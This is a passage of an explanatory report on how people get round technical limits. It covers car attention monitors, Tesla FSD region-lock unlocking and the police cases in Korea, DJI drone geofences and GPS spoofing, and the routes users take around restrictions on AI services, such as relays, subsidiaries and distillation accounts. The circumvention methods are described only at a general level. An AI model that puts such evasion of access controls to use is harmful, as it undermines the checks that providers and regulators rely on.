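Despite the safeguards, some drivers misunderstood their role. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The design of the systems may explain part of this difference. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, for instance, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explores another design feature. But the owners also differed, with Super Cruise users being older, for example.

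### Would a camera teach better habits?

The IIHS and MIT studies both involved torque sensors and software from 2022 or earlier, so their results may not carry over to cars that monitor the driver's face with a camera. A road test by the American Automobile Association, *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), gives some reason for optimism. At 65 mph, drivers could stay disengaged for about six miles with steering-wheel monitoring. With a camera, they could still do so for about two miles, or nearly two minutes.

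Subaru's DriverFocus camera monitors drivers even when no automation is on. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 owners. About 87% drove with the system on most or all of the time, partly because it usually turns back on whenever the car starts. Among those who used it, 63% said it helped them avoid distractions. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and those who dislike being monitored may have been less likely to respond.

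The answers also show that drivers and designers can disagree about what counts as paying attention. Drivers were asked what they had been doing when the car gave a warning they thought was unjustified. Changing lanes was mentioned by 52%, which is a fair complaint, but 37% mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is the kind of distraction the warning is meant to catch.

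In the San Antonio crash, brief forward glances reset Ford's distraction timer. A driver could learn when to glance, much as the Autopilot volunteers learned when to nudge the wheel. A survey of opinions cannot show whether Subaru drivers have learned their camera's timing.

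## How have self-driving systems been used in places and by people the rules exclude?

In 2026, Tesla owners in several countries switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in cars not approved to use it. They had to bypass a region lock rather than an attention monitor.

### The same car from two factories

Tesla fits the same computer to its cars whether or not local regulators have approved FSD, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*. A region lock keeps the feature off where they have not. This lets Tesla build one car for many markets and turn FSD on with a software update once a regulator agrees. But it also means that a car in an unapproved country already contains everything FSD needs, including the cameras and driving software. Owners unlocked FSD with modules, priced at around €500, that connected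 to the CAN bus and sent the car false information about its eligibility. Authenticated messages inside the car and entitlements held on a server could make this harder, as a later section explains.

In South Korea, a Tesla's eligibility for FSD depends on where it was built. Under the country's free trade agreement with the US, American-made vehicles that meet US federal safety standards are exempt from Korean safety certification, but cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory are not. The exemption allowed Tesla to launch FSD in November 2025 on the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck. In July 2026, the company extended it to American-made Model 3s and Model Ys, as Bizhankook's *Tesla FSD V14 Lite Launched in Korea… Is My Car Eligible?* reported. Tesla has supplied Korea from Shanghai with Model Ys since 2023 and Model 3s since 2024, so the eligible cars are mostly older ones, and owners of newer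 cars of the same models can be excluded.

The change in July also helps explain why published figures for the share of Korean Teslas that qualify differ so much. The lowest, 1.2%, covers only cars sold in 2025, of which 719 out of 59,916 were eligible, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"*. The Investor, a Korean business news site, reported 2.4% in spring 2026. That figure covers all 180,684 Teslas registered in the country, of which 4,292 were qualifying Model S, Model X or Cybertruck vehicles.

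Lee (2026) reports in *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* that about 45,000 American-made Teslas with FSD were on Korean roads by October. Older Model 3s and Model Ys probably account for most of the tenfold rise. Lee doesn't give the total number of Teslas in Korea, but Tesla registered 89,148 new cars there between January and September. Depending on how many of those were already in the spring total, the country probably had between 181,000 and 270,000 Teslas by then, so roughly 17% to 25% would be eligible. The 45,000 may include cars whose owners never bought FSD, so the share who can use it could be lower.

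### From a warning to 80 suspects

The unlocking devices began to spread widely in March 2026, according to a social media post by the technology site PiunikaWeb that Teslarati reproduced. On 31 March, South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport warned owners not to use them, after Tesla Korea found a vulnerability in its cars' software and reported it to the ministry as a cybersecurity threat. At the time, the ministry cited confirmed cases abroad and growing concern that Korean owners would follow, DigitalToday reported.

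The ministry cited two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Article 29 bars vehicles that do not meet safety standards from the road, and the ministry counts a car with unlocked FSD as one of them. Article 35 prohibits changing, installing, adding or deleting software without authorisation if this could affect safe driving. The law therefore covers both unlocking the feature and driving the car afterwards. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. Tesla Korea also notified owners, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Korea and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation*, that the warranty applied only while a car remained in its factory-certified state and that Tesla would accept no responsibility for accidents involving unauthorised devices.

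By 9 April, Tesla was shutting FSD off remotely. Electrek wrote that owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that the company had woken their cars, detected the modules and returned the cars to basic Autopilot. Tesla had been monitoring vehicle logs for abnormal behaviour. It also told owners by email that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using a device, and that it could refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage.

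Reports differ on how long the shut-offs were meant to last. Electrek wrote that owners in China received in-car messages banning them permanently, even if they had paid for FSD. But Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* quotes in full a message telling owners that an update would soon be available and that "some features may be enabled again" once they installed it. Tesla may have treated owners differently by country, or it may have been offering to restore only the basic functions.

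In Korea, Tesla carries out the shut-offs under the rules on vehicle cybersecurity management. The ministry said that attempts to unlock FSD fell sharply in April. But some cars still showed attempts, and on 23 April the ministry announced that it had asked the police to investigate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request from Ministry of Land*. Park Yong-gap, a member of the National Assembly's transport committee, later released data showing 85 recorded attempts by 28 April.

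These figures cover only detected attempts and don't show how many succeeded. Privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars, and industry officials thought that Tesla's software updates had limited effect, as The Investor reported. The fall in recorded attempts is therefore hard to interpret. Some owners probably gave up when they learned of the penalties, but others may have become better at avoiding detection. Police later found that some suspects had discussed online how to keep the car from recording what they had done.

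On 27 October, Seoul police announced that they had referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. The fullest account is in IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese report based on Korean news agencies. Some suspects had bought devices from Europe or China, while others, who worked in IT, had made their own. None of the reports links the 80 suspects, who were referred by one city's police, to the 85 attempts, which were recorded up to six months earlier.

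Some English-language headlines reported the referrals as arrests, including Kenney (2026), *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*. The confusion probably comes from the Korean word *geomgeo*, which appears in Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026). Translators often render it as "arrest", but Korean police also use it when they identify a suspect without detaining anyone. The headline of Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) uses only *songchi*, the word for sending a case to prosecutors. A German summary of the press coverage, Schock (2026), *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, states that police referred the cases without arresting anyone. The 80 were still only suspects, and prosecutors had not yet decided what to do with the cases.

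### The claim of 100,000 owners in China

A much larger number circulated in April, when Teslarati wrote that more than 100,000 owners in China alone had "reportedly" installed unlocking devices. Teslarati named no source, and the PiunikaWeb post in the article says the devices had spread widely but gives no figure.

*Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, a summary of another site's article by the aggregator ThreatCluster, uses the same number for cars worldwide in which Tesla had disabled FSD, rather than for devices installed in China. One version may well be a garbled copy of the other.

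Without an original source, the figure is no better than a rumour. It may be too high, because the devices had been spreading widely for only about a month, and the Korean authorities recorded just 85 attempts among about 176,000 ineligible Teslas, or roughly one for every 2,000 cars. But Korea is a poor guide to China, because Korean owners had been publicly warned that they could go to prison, and the count excludes undetected attempts. Tesla is in the best position to know the true number because it searched its cars for the devices.

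### Safety and ownership

Korean police warned that FSD activated without authorisation might misread the road or do something the driver did not intend. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, agreed that running unvalidated driver-assistance software on public roads is "genuinely dangerous". The approval process lets a regulator check a system against local roads and traffic law before the public uses it. An owner who unlocks the system before approval exposes everyone nearby to that risk without their consent.

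So far there is little evidence of harm. Schock reports that police knew of no crashes resulting from the unlocking, but this is not very reassuring given so few confirmed cases over a few months.

The safety argument is also awkward for the Korean authorities, because they have never tested FSD in the cars that may legally use it. Tesla Korea's country manager, Seo Young-deuk, admitted the lack of testing to the National Assembly in October. Lee reported that he said the company had not requested a test but would undergo one if the government set up a procedure. The ministry said it could not block FSD in American-made cars because there was no international standard. This is surprising, since UN Regulation No 171 covers Level 2 systems.

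An unlocked Model Y from Shanghai may therefore drive much like a legal one from the US, but there are still reasons to treat them differently. Tesla had released FSD for the legal car, and could monitor and update the software knowing what was connected to the car. In the unlocked car, an unauthorised module was sending messages on the CAN bus, and nobody had tested the software with that module.

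The owners' main complaint is that Tesla sold them something they could not use. Alexander Kristensen, a Swedish buyer, paid 77,000 kronor (about $8,000) for FSD with his first car in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Several dates for European approval had passed without it, and when the shut-offs began, owners were expecting a decision from the Dutch regulator on 10 April. Carscoops noted that some of them might have risked their warranty and their access to FSD only weeks before they could have used it legally.

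In South Korea, 98 owners sued Tesla in December 2024 to recover the price of the FSD option, around 10 million won. At a hearing in Seoul on 5 March 2026, their lawyer argued that Tesla had deceived buyers by encouraging them to think FSD would arrive soon, when some cars might be scrapped before it did. Tesla blamed government regulation for the delay and said the contract promised no date. It also argued that it had delivered a significant part of the option when it launched the supervised version in Korea, The Asia Business Daily reported. That argument is weak for owners of Chinese-built cars, which could not run the supervised version either. The court did not rule at the hearing.

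Some buyers paid for a car that would eventually drive itself, so approval would not satisfy them. In April 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the computers and cameras to drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). An owner who unlocks one of these cars still gets only a Level 2 system.

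Some of the people who unlocked FSD may never have paid for it. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, told The Investor that American-built Teslas cost about 20 million won more than Chinese-built ones, and that FSD cost another 8 to 9 million. He thought some drivers wanted FSD without paying either amount. Those drivers would have little basis for complaining that Tesla had charged them for a feature it did not deliver. The reports on the 80 suspects do not say how many had bought the option.

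The shut-offs also raised the question of how much control a carmaker should keep over a car it has sold. Electrek thought Tesla was right to act against the devices, but called its ability to wake a car, inspect its software and withdraw a paid feature "an extraordinary level of control". Tesla had previously used similar powers to remove Autopilot from used cars sold by other dealers. According to Teslarati, Tesla gave no refunds when it disabled FSD.

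A temporary shut-off is easy to defend because it keeps an unapproved feature off the road and leaves the owner with a working car. A permanent ban is harder to justify on safety grounds, since it would continue even after the regulator approved FSD and the owner removed the device. The ban may deter other owners, and Tesla has some reason to distrust someone who has already tampered with the car. But a permanent ban without a refund is a heavy penalty for Tesla to impose by itself when the owner has paid thousands of dollars.

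Electrek also suggested that devices that silence an attention monitor are arguably more dangerous than those that defeat a region lock. This seems right, at least if the driver who unlocks FSD watches the road as carefully as the rules require elsewhere. A driver who fools the monitor removes the main protection against FSD's mistakes, even where the system is legal.

### Children travelling alone in robotaxis

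Robotaxi companies also limit who may ride. Waymo, the largest US operator, has required passengers under 18 in California to ride with an adult. Some parents have sent their children alone by ordering the car on their own accounts. This required no device because the account was genuine and the app could not directly verify who would get in.

Waymo has more control over its cars than Tesla has over its customers' cars, because it owns them, has cameras in the cabin, and employs support staff who can speak to passengers during a trip. But it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old on video. Ending the trip can also be dangerous. When Tesla disables FSD, the owner can still drive home, but a robotaxi that ends a trip early could leave a child alone at the roadside. It will often be safer to complete the journey and take action against the account holder afterwards.

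Since July 2025, Waymo has let passengers aged 14 to 17 in Phoenix ride alone using accounts linked to a parent's. Parents can follow the trip, and Waymo has trained some of its support staff to help young riders. Teenagers with these accounts no longer need to borrow an adult's, and the company knows that it is carrying a minor. Younger children still may not ride alone, so their parents still have the same reason to break the rule.

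In California, Waymo shares the decision with the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The commission's first pilot programme for driverless rides, set up in 2018, allowed only adults to book them. Such a rule is easy to enforce against the account holder, but it does not stop an adult from booking a ride for a child.

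## How have drone pilots got round no-fly zones and flight limits?

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and for about ten years its software stopped them from flying over airports, prisons and power plants. Pilots could get round this restriction in several ways, including by using a drone that never had it. DJI withdrew its no-fly zones between January 2024 and early 2026.

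### A position, a map and a refusal

A DJI drone calculates its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map of no-fly zones (Leswing, *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, 2015). Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of several DJI models in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI’s DroneID* (2023) and found that the flight controller, the onboard computer that keeps the drone stable, checked an internal database of these zones before it approved a take-off.

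A drone's position is a much better proxy signal than steering torque, because a no-fly zone restricts only where the drone can fly. A geofence can still fail if the drone reports a false position or its map of no-fly zones is out of date. It can also block a pilot who has permission to fly.

In *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) measured how pilots behaved in each of the four kinds of zone DJI used. In February and March 2018, they used a rooftop receiver in Tampa, Florida, to pick up the identification signals of passing DJI drones. Over 19 days, it logged 258 flights by 77 drones.

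| Zone | What the software did | How a pilot could continue | Flights in Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Displayed a message | Fly on | 227 (88%) |
| Enhanced Warning | Displayed a message and restricted flight | Override in the app | 129 (50%) |
| Authorisation | Displayed a message and restricted flight | Unlock with a verified DJI account | 2 (0.7%) |
| Restricted | Prevented flight | Apply to DJI | 0 |

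The zones overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way. In 2018, AVweb covered a second study by the same university that also found zones deterred few pilots if they only gave a warning or were easy to override.

The Tampa figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it. There is no estimate of how many pilots would have flown in the Restricted Zones without the block, and a pilot who had disabled the geofence might also have disabled the signal the receiver picked up. The researchers also inferred from a drone's location that its pilot had seen a warning and carried on. Flying in a warning zone can be legal, so many of these pilots may have had no reason to stop.

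Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DJI as saying that its drones slowed down and hovered at the edge of a no-fly zone. If a drone got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but could not make it climb. This was a sensible way to enforce the limit, since a drone that stopped its motors would fall on anyone below.

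DJI introduced no-fly zones around airports in 2013 and extended them after one of its drones crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015. An update that November added temporary restrictions, such as those around forest fires, and introduced self-authorisation, which let pilots unlock some zones themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card. An airline, for example, might have a good reason to fly a drone at an airport to inspect its own planes. In 2018, DJI redrew its airport zones and added "bow tie" shapes to protect the approaches to runways, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

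For the strictest zones, pilots still had to apply to DJI for an unlock. The Swiss aviation regulator FOCA told pilots in *Geofencing DJI* (2023) they would have to prove they had permission, for instance from the airport. Even a flight inside a closed football stadium could require an unlock.

### Height and distance

Near airports, DJI's map also limited height. Just outside the inner no-fly circle, a drone could climb to 20 metres. The ceiling then rose at a 15-degree angle out to about a mile from the circle. A separate cap of 500 metres applied everywhere.

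That cap was about four times the usual US legal limit of 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground. In Tampa, 47 of the 258 flights went above the legal limit, and the highest reached 1,606 feet, just under DJI's cap of 1,640. Some of these pilots may have had special permission, but those who didn't could break the law without bypassing any safeguard.

A distance limit sets a maximum radius around the take-off point or the pilot. The law, however, generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Software can easily measure distance but cannot detect whether the pilot can see the drone, so the radius is only a proxy for supervision. Schiller and colleagues put the radio range of recent DJI models at about 15 kilometres, much farther than a pilot can see the drone.

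### Altered software, false positions and misused permissions

Schiller and colleagues give detailed evidence that owners could remove DJI's limits. One of their scenarios involved someone who had the drone, its remote control and the connected phone, and wanted to switch off the geofence. That person could be the owner or a thief. They found 16 vulnerabilities, affecting four of the five devices they tested. Some gave them privileged access to the software, which a user could exploit to disable or bypass the limits. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) noted in a correction to its press release that DJI has fixed the flaws. Schiller and colleagues give no count of the owners who removed the limits.

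In 2020, the security firm Synacktiv criticised one of DJI's apps for updating itself in a way that allegedly broke the rules of Google's app store. DJI replied that automatic updates helped protect the integrity of its no-fly zones. Forced updates can close loopholes, but like Tesla's remote shut-offs, they raise the question of how much control a maker should have over a product its customers own.

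A pilot can also interfere with the satellite signal instead of the software. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) criticises existing geofences for typically relying on onboard GPS alone, which creates a single point of vulnerability. A forged ("spoofed") GPS signal can make the receiver report a position outside a zone while the drone is inside it. Blocking the signal leaves the software with no position to compare with the map. The designer must then either ground every drone that loses reception or let pilots escape the geofence by blocking the signal. Authenticated satellite signals, which a later section covers, can expose a forgery but cannot replace a missing signal.

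Pilots could also abuse unlock requests more simply, by unlocking a zone they had no legal right to enter. A verified account identified the pilot to DJI, but self-authorisation did not establish that the pilot had permission to fly. The two Tampa flights in Authorisation Zones may have been examples, but Wallace and colleagues did not check whether those pilots had permission.

Other pilots could avoid geofencing by choosing a drone without it. In 2015, Leswing reported that DJI's rival 3D Robotics had just introduced a geofence, while smaller makers such as Hexo supported the idea but had not fully implemented it. People who build their own drones can decide whether to include one. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes geofencing as something a designer can integrate into the drone or its ground station, and lists several widely used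 flight controllers for civilian drones, including ArduPilot and PX4. In 2015, a US senator proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the country, but the bill stalled. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told Hunterbrook Media that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing.

Some pilots kept flying despite warnings. In a case involving the Cape Canaveral space base in Florida, a Canadian visitor named Pan faced three charges of unlawfully photographing defence installations from the air. DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI's system had issued several geofencing and airspace warnings, and that the drone's data logs directly contradicted Pan's statements. The log of the warnings was useful to investigators. A judge sentenced Pan to probation in August 2025, and the US deported him.

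### Why DJI gave up its no-fly zones

In January 2024, DJI began turning its no-fly zones in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany, into Enhanced Warning Zones, where pilots see a warning in the app and decide for themselves whether to fly. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI (2025) made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and in the remaining EU countries that month. In a later notice, DJI (2025) set 17 November as the start date for the rest of the world, with agricultural drones to follow from December and the unlock service to close in early 2026.

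DJI's first reason was that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. Defending the US change, it added that regulators had not chosen to mandate geofencing in more than a decade. It also described the system as having "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would by default "not fly into or take off in" sensitive places.

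Pilots also need to know the rules and follow them, and many did not. *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Wallace, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) used the same type of receiver to study flights in controlled airspace. Most of the drones lacked FAA approval and a third flew too high, according to Embry-Riddle's summary, *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. Of the flights that exceeded the local height limit, 44% went above 500 feet, where they could endanger crewed aircraft.

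DJI had a stronger complaint about its own maps. It had drawn its airport zones from an international template that did not always match the FAA's data. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system, LAANC, and still have to wait hours or days for DJI to unlock the drone, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). That delay is a serious problem for a rescue team. Bad maps and slow unlocking are reasons to improve a geofence as much as to remove it. DJI could, at least in principle, have adopted the official map and let the drone accept an official approval.

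The third reason was Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone and helps the authorities find its pilot. DJI compares it to a licence plate. The company told Hunterbrook Media that the US requirement for Remote ID, in effect since early 2024, gave the authorities the tools to enforce existing rules. The FAA does punish individual pilots. It revoked the licence of one who flew in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, in September 2025.

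Remote ID cannot stop a drone from entering a zone, and it can also be circumvented. Schiller and colleagues found that faking the phone's location made DroneID, DJI's own version, report the pilot in the wrong place. In one published example, it placed the drone in Bochum, Germany, and its pilot on the French Riviera, and the software did not check whether this was plausible. *Not the Drones You're Looking For*, a talk by security researchers, described how attackers could fake entire drones and operators, both in DroneID and in the reference implementation of the standard behind US and European rules. DJI did not encrypt DroneID, so anyone nearby with suitable equipment could also read an honest pilot's location.

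Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was a prominent critic of the withdrawal of automatic geofencing. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that it had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. Engadget also pointed out that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams. The geofence used to cover these drones, but their owners could now fly them into a restricted area without either safeguard.

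Some people suspected a political motive for the change, because DJI was facing a possible ban in the US. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* left the question open. DJI denied a political motive and said it had planned the US change months earlier. The timing supports DJI's account, since the company had started making the change in Europe a year before.

### The collision over Los Angeles

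On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the roof of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades wildfire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft with two crew members on board, and tore a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. The aircraft landed safely but needed repairs. The FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

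DJI had not yet removed its US no-fly zones when the collision happened, so the case is an example of a hard limit that failed to prevent a flight, although critics cited it as a warning of what drones without a geofence could do. The reason may have been an outdated map. According to a DroneXL article that Hunterbrook Media quotes, a drone needed an internet connection before take-off to receive new temporary restrictions. This was less of a problem for airport zones, because their locations are fixed.

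Akemann's lawyers told Courthouse News (2025) that he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed. They had an interest in sharing the blame, and a geofence failure does not excuse flying a drone out of sight towards a wildfire. Still, a pilot who is used to being stopped by geofences may wrongly assume that a flight is allowed whenever the drone takes off, much as some drivers rely on attention reminders to know when to look up.

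Engadget reported that the drone may not have been transmitting Remote ID, and that the FBI expected to need other investigative methods to find the pilot. Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, citing the need to deter others, and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

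### Did incidents rise after the withdrawal?

If the no-fly zones had been preventing many dangerous flights, incidents should have increased once DJI removed them. Several sources give relevant counts. Airspace Watch (2025) and Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, report the FAA's figures for drone sightings near US airports. PoliticsHome (2025) obtained the number of reported drone incursions at British airports, and DroneXL (2026) gives the UK regulator's count of air ambulance flights that drones disrupted. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports US Forest Service figures for sightings over wildfires.

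| Measure | Before withdrawal | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| US airport sightings, January–March | about 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
| US airport sightings, April–June | – | 617 (2025), 601 (2026) |
| UK airport incursions | 43 (2023) | 70 (2024), 83 (2025, to 9 October) |
| UK air ambulance flights disrupted | 8 (2023) | 6 (2024), 9 (2025) |
| US wildfire sightings | 125 (2018–2024, total) | 218 (2025) |

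Drone sightings rose 25.6% in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which looks bad for DJI. But by the first quarter of 2026 they had fallen back to about their earlier level, even though the no-fly zones were still gone. Sightings then nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026. That increase made headlines, but it was probably seasonal, as sightings tend to rise in warmer weather, and the quarter's total was slightly lower than in the same quarter of 2025.

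The British airport figures fit the critics' case best. Reported incursions rose by 63% in the first year after the change and were on course to rise again in the second. However, air ambulance disruptions fell in the first year, and the numbers are so small that a few more or fewer incidents would reverse the trend. An air ambulance may also land in a field or a street, where DJI had no reason to put a no-fly zone.

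The Eaton and Palisades fires near Los Angeles, which began before the geofence was withdrawn in the US, accounted for 184 of the 218 drone sightings near wildfires in 2025. The remaining 34 still exceed the previous average of about 18 a year. The loss of the geofence could explain the increase, but so could the number of fires or greater vigilance after the collision.

DJI said in January 2025 that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk". According to Unmanned Airspace, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recorded seven drone occurrences involving crewed aircraft in 2024, and no deaths or serious injuries. This is somewhat reassuring, but only some countries had lost their no-fly zones that year, and with so few incidents, a moderate increase in risk would be almost impossible to detect.

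In all the sightings data, many of the reported drones may not have been drones. In June 2026, a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone on the approach to New York's JFK airport, but an inspection found no damage. sUAS News' *Airprox Reality Check* (2025), an open letter to the British board that examines near misses, describes a supposed drone encounter in which F-15 fighter jets turned out to be present. It asks the board to consider reviewing more than 800 earlier reports. The letter comes from the drone sector, which has an interest in lower numbers, but the American examples suggest that its doubts are reasonable. A report can disrupt flights even if it is mistaken. In September 2026, Reagan National Airport in Washington briefly paused flights after pilots of two aircraft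 reported a drone, according to ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026).

The amount of flying also changed. Automated approvals for US drone flights near airports rose by 9.2% in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace, so some increase in incidents would be unsurprising even if pilots behaved as before. Pilots also had to connect to the internet and accept an update to remove the geofence, so some drones may have kept the old zones for months.

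The counts therefore cannot show whether the withdrawal made flying more dangerous. They make a large, lasting rise in US airport sightings unlikely, but they could easily hide a smaller effect. Repeating the Tampa measurements inside former Restricted Zones would be a better test, because a receiver would not record a fighter jet as a drone. Wallace and colleagues detected no flights in those zones in 2018, so detecting even a few now would be informative.

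A recent prosecution involved the kind of flight that such a study might find. In March 2026, Marco Antonio Ochoa launched a drone from a public observation park between two active runways at Charlotte's international airport. He pleaded guilty in September and faces up to a year in prison (Ryan, *Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport*, 2026). Ryan does not give the drone's make, but if it was a DJI model, the old geofence would probably have kept it on the ground.

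## How do users get round limits on AI services and agents?

AI companies run most of their commercial models on their own servers, which gives them more control than a drone maker has over a geofence that runs on the pilot's own machine. But the server receives only an account name, a payment method, a network address and some text, which are weak evidence of who is asking and from where. Many of the published figures come from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and describe its own customers.

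### Country and ownership

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but some people there use it anyway. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of the company's account bans, describes a user who knew that the service excluded mainland China and at first wrote to Claude only in English. The user's account lasted more than a year.

Companies in unsupported regions could sign up through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ownership test fits Anthropic's stated worry that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or help the intelligence services. Ownership is harder to check than location, because a network address can't be used to identify a company's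 shareholders.

Some users still got round the new rule. In July 2026, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Ant's staff had reached Anthropic's coding agent "through workarounds". Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) also named ByteDance and gave the routes as overseas entities and cloud services.

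Other users go through an intermediary. A relay server pools many AI accounts and issues its own keys to customers, so the AI company sees the relay and not the people using it. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of those relays, so no single provider could have shut most of them down. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell access to users in China. Nobody has published a count of those users. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined, over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, but everyone in an office can share one address.

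The largest documented cases involve distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

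Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with all three companies and advocates export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Its announcement does not include the underlying records. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, warned of similar campaigns by Chinese companies, which gives the general claim some support.

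A single request in such a campaign can look harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. This method would miss someone using a relay for ordinary work. Network traffic is also ambiguous. Seventeen of the relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received, and Markovic notes that this could indicate large-scale automated querying. But an ordinary coding agent also sends far more than it receives, because it resends the files and the conversation with each request. Team Cymru could not read the prompts to check which it was.

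Citing Anthropic's prospectus, 袁 reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. 袁 thinks Chinese users obviously contributed a considerable part, which is plausible, but the figure covers breaches of every kind and leaves out customers Anthropic never caught.

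Account bans are also an imperfect measure of circumvention, since the totals include fraud, abuse and other violations as well as breaches of the regional rules. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The next update, Anthropic (2026), reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This roughly eightfold rise could reflect more rule-breaking, better detection or resellers who open accounts in bulk. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, or about 11%.

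### Nationality and age

In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required the company to exclude foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension prevented users from getting access by lying about their nationality, but it also shut out every American customer for more than two weeks.

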